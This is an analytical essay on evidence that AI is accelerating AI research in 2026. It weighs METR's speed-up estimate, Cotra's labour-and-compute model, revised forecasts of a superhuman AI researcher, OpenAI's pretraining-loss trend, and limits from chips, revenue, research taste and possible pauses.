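Researchers would have to work far more than 1.7 times as fast to achieve this, for two reasons that Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. First, better methods are only one source of progress. The other is growth in training computation, which AI has not sped up, so methods have to improve more than 1.7 times as fast to make up for it. Second, researchers need computation to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computation for experiments matter equally:

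pace of improvement in methods = √(speed of researchers × computation for experiments)

Both inputs on the right are relative to what they would have been without AI. If computation for experiments stays at 1, researchers have to work four times as fast to double the pace at which methods improve.

Cotra's figures imply that better methods accounted for between half and two-thirds of earlier progress. Applied to a 1.7-fold pace, her reasoning gives:

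| | Methods were two-thirds of progress | Methods were half of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Pace of improvement in methods | 2.05 | 2.4 |
| Speed of researchers | 4.2 | 5.8 |

In the last column, training computation still contributes 0.5, so better methods have to contribute 1.2 instead of 0.5, which is 2.4 times as much. The square of 2.4 is about 5.8.

Even this may be too low for today's researchers, because as a company uses up the easier ideas faster, it needs more and more labour to keep the same pace. Cotra estimates very roughly that Anthropic's researchers now work ten times as fast as they would without AI.

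In informal Slack polls, the company's staff put the figure at about 12. The agreement is weak evidence, because people voted with emoji and developers in METR's first trial had badly misjudged how much AI helped them. The result also depends on giving labour and computation equal weight in the formula. If labour's weight were 70% instead of 50%, researchers would need to work only 2.8 to 3.5 times as fast.

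If no part of research could substitute for another, AI's help would soon reach a limit. Readers of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa discussed a case in which coding takes half of researchers' time and every experiment needs a fixed amount of thought. Even if coding took no time, researchers could then run at most twice as many experiments. By mid-2026, Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Either the engineers can partly replace careful thought with more experiments, or much of the additional code is of little use.

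### How the assessment surprised forecasters

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that its forecasts had barely changed and that it was somewhat more confident in them. Even Kokotajlo's version of its model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. If METR's estimate is right, it is strong evidence against the model, though not proof, because it covers only one company. The speed-up is about five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, although events had previously been running behind it.

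Lifland and colleagues responded by moving their forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best researchers without AI. Kokotajlo's median had previously been the end of 2028. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

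They compared several ways of extending recent trends:

| What they extended | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing speed-up from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
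| Their full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research taste is the ability to choose promising experiments and interpret the results. The full model gives the earliest date partly because the simulations that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up usually already have AI with better taste. In the median case, the AI's taste matched that of a median researcher in September 2026. Limiting the simulations further to those with a speed-up of only 1.2 in May moved the date later.

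The five methods mostly agree, but most of them rely on data from Anthropic or on the recent rise in benchmark scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If AI's share of the speed-up is much smaller than METR thinks, several of the methods give dates that are too early for the same reason. They are more useful for showing what METR's estimate implies than for testing it.

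Other forecasters were also surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier.

Forecasts of full automation were already moving earlier before METR's report. In Redwood Research's article on very large programming tasks, Greenblatt had raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to just under 30%. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research happening without any people by that date at over 60%.

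*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely progress was to become three times as fast if AI came to beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The median expert gave only a 20.5% chance, and the median superforecaster 18%. METR's estimate of a doubling makes those probabilities look low, though it doesn't settle the question.

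### What a faster pace does to forecast dates

Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 thinks AI needs another four years of progress at the old pace, until December 2030, to do a software engineer's whole job. At 1.7 times that pace, the same progress would take about 28 months instead of 48, and AI would get there in April 2029.

If the pace keeps rising, it takes less time. A year at 1.7 times the old pace produces as much progress as 20.4 months did before, leaving 27.6 months' worth. If the pace then rises to 2.5 times the old one, the rest takes 11 months, for a total of 23 months instead of 28. At a constant pace, METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 times the old one gives totals from 37 months down to 16.

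This correction should apply only to forecasts based on the old pace. The recent pace, with the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, already reflects any help AI gives its developers, so dividing 3.6 by 1.7 would count that help twice.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, based on pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen after its initial training on an enormous body of text. Models eventually reach the top of the scale on benchmarks, but they can nearly always get a little better at predicting text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use loss to compare their models and set shared safety limits (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

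Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used data on 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among. If the logarithm is natural, perplexity had been falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by 14% a year.

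This doesn't mean that AI made research seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to make its pretraining runs larger. Its president described the model of about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If so, OpenAI solved an old problem and then quickly used the ideas and chips it had accumulated, which it could have done without help from AI. Nine months is too short a period to show whether the company has merely caught up or will continue at this pace.

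Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. At 15 points a year, that gap is about a year and a half of progress, and much of it came from reinforcement learning.

In 2026, capability indices did not speed up as sharply as loss improved. METR tentatively attributes this gap to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The loss data show that pretraining has not run out of improvements, but the gap makes them a poor basis for changing a forecast date.

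### Chips, power and money

If an AI company runs short of chips, electricity or money, the shortage affects all three domains, because the same models prove theorems, write programs and look for vulnerabilities.

Cotra's figures imply that growth in training computation accounted for a third to a half of earlier progress. If Anthropic is now progressing at twice the earlier pace and its training computation stopped growing, better methods alone would still give 1.5 to 1.67 times the earlier pace. The actual pace would be lower, because researchers also need chips for experiments. A shortage of chips or power could therefore cancel much of the recent speed-up, but it probably wouldn't stop progress.

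Money has not been the limit so far. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Revenue can't keep growing that fast. The three companies in AI Digest's survey had annualized revenue of about $30 billion at the end of 2025, and four years of eightfold annual growth would multiply it by 4,096, to more than $120 trillion, about as much as the world produces in a year. Spending on chips will also have to grow more slowly before 2030, unless investors pay for the difference.

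### Data and the cost of experiments

Companies could run short of good text for pretraining, which would slow progress in every domain. OpenAI's models have recently reached a lower loss, which is evidence that this hasn't happened yet, at least for code.

Companies can produce training tasks cheaply where a program checks the results, but not for long-term software maintenance. A shortage of tasks should therefore mainly delay progress in the parts of programming that tests can't check. It should have much less effect on proving stated theorems or finding memory flaws.

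The time that experiments take would slow AI progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies two obstacles: a fixed number of chips limits how many experiments a company can run at once, and training each new generation of models may take months. According to gw, outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. If each run took three months and had to wait for the previous one to finish, a company could train only four generations a year, even if its researchers worked a hundred times as fast.

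Forethought thinks companies could work around limited computing power, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for experiments and training runs. A method that halves the computation for a given result lets a company run the same experiment in half the time. It is unknown whether these savings would keep pace with the need for computation. Small experiments can also be misleading, since some methods that work in small models fail in large ones.

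*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the best evidence that experiments aren't yet holding Anthropic back, but Anthropic redacted the details.

### Research judgement

AI still seems bad at deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models by having them choose between proposals in 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' judgements 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, newer models did no better than chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by ten points, so the rerun doesn't show that judgement is getting worse. But it gives no sign of the rapid improvement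 models have made in programming. METR's judgement tasks and Epoch AI's tests on its own work point to the same weakness.

The TASTE result fits badly with the AI Futures Project's full model, in which AI's research taste typically matches a median researcher's by September 2026. One of the two is probably misleading. TASTE may measure the wrong thing, because its correct answers are experts' opinions about safety proposals, while a company improving its models can test an idea by running an experiment. A researcher who can test a hundred ideas needs less judgement than one who can test three. But large training runs are too expensive for this approach, so choosing which ones to run still takes good judgement.

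Poor judgement mainly limits AI on work that is hard to check, such as choosing a fruitful definition in mathematics or redesigning a large program. But if AI can't choose good experiments, it will speed up AI research less, which will also delay improvements in work that is easier to check, such as proving theorems or finding vulnerabilities.

### Pauses and legal limits

Companies or governments could also slow AI progress on purpose. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Pachocki has proposed that companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measures, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

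In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He is eager to work on shared measures, but points out that loss does not measure gains from reinforcement learning, so a company held to a limit on loss could still improve its models that way. It could also keep looking for better methods while it waited, and then progress unusually fast once the limit rose. A one-year pause in pretraining might therefore delay better models by much less than a year.

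No such agreement is in force. Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to regulate their own safety, which makes a binding American limit unlikely for now. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argued that competition between companies was probably the main force behind progress in 2025. This competition gives each company a reason not to slow down alone. An effective pause would delay AI progress in all three domains.

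### Whether progress will slow before 2030

AI progress could slow if much of the recent speed-up can't be repeated. Anthropic's adoption of large-scale training for reasoning models and OpenAI's clearing of its two-year pretraining backlog could each happen only once. Revenue can't grow eightfold every year until 2030, so spending on chips will have to grow more slowly. As good ideas become harder to find, researchers will need ever more help from AI just to maintain today's pace, but AI has shown little improvement in the judgement needed to choose among ideas.

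A slowdown would have to be severe, or come very soon, to put AI behind the old trend. In the earlier example, AI needs four years of progress at the old pace. If it progresses at 1.7 times that pace for one year and then returns to the old pace, it still finishes in about 40 months instead of 48, around the end of March 2030. It would finish later than the old trend implies only if progress fell below the old pace. If progress fell to half the old pace after the first year, for example, AI would finish in July 2032.

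Defenders of early dates can also point out that AI can improve at work a computer can check without becoming a better judge of research in general. It has already passed demanding human standards in contest programming and in solving stated mathematical problems, so a later slowdown can't delay those milestones. Most of the uncertainty is about work that is hard to check, such as maintaining a large program for years. Poor judgement and a lack of good training examples could delay progress on this work for a long time, even if companies had all the chips they wanted.
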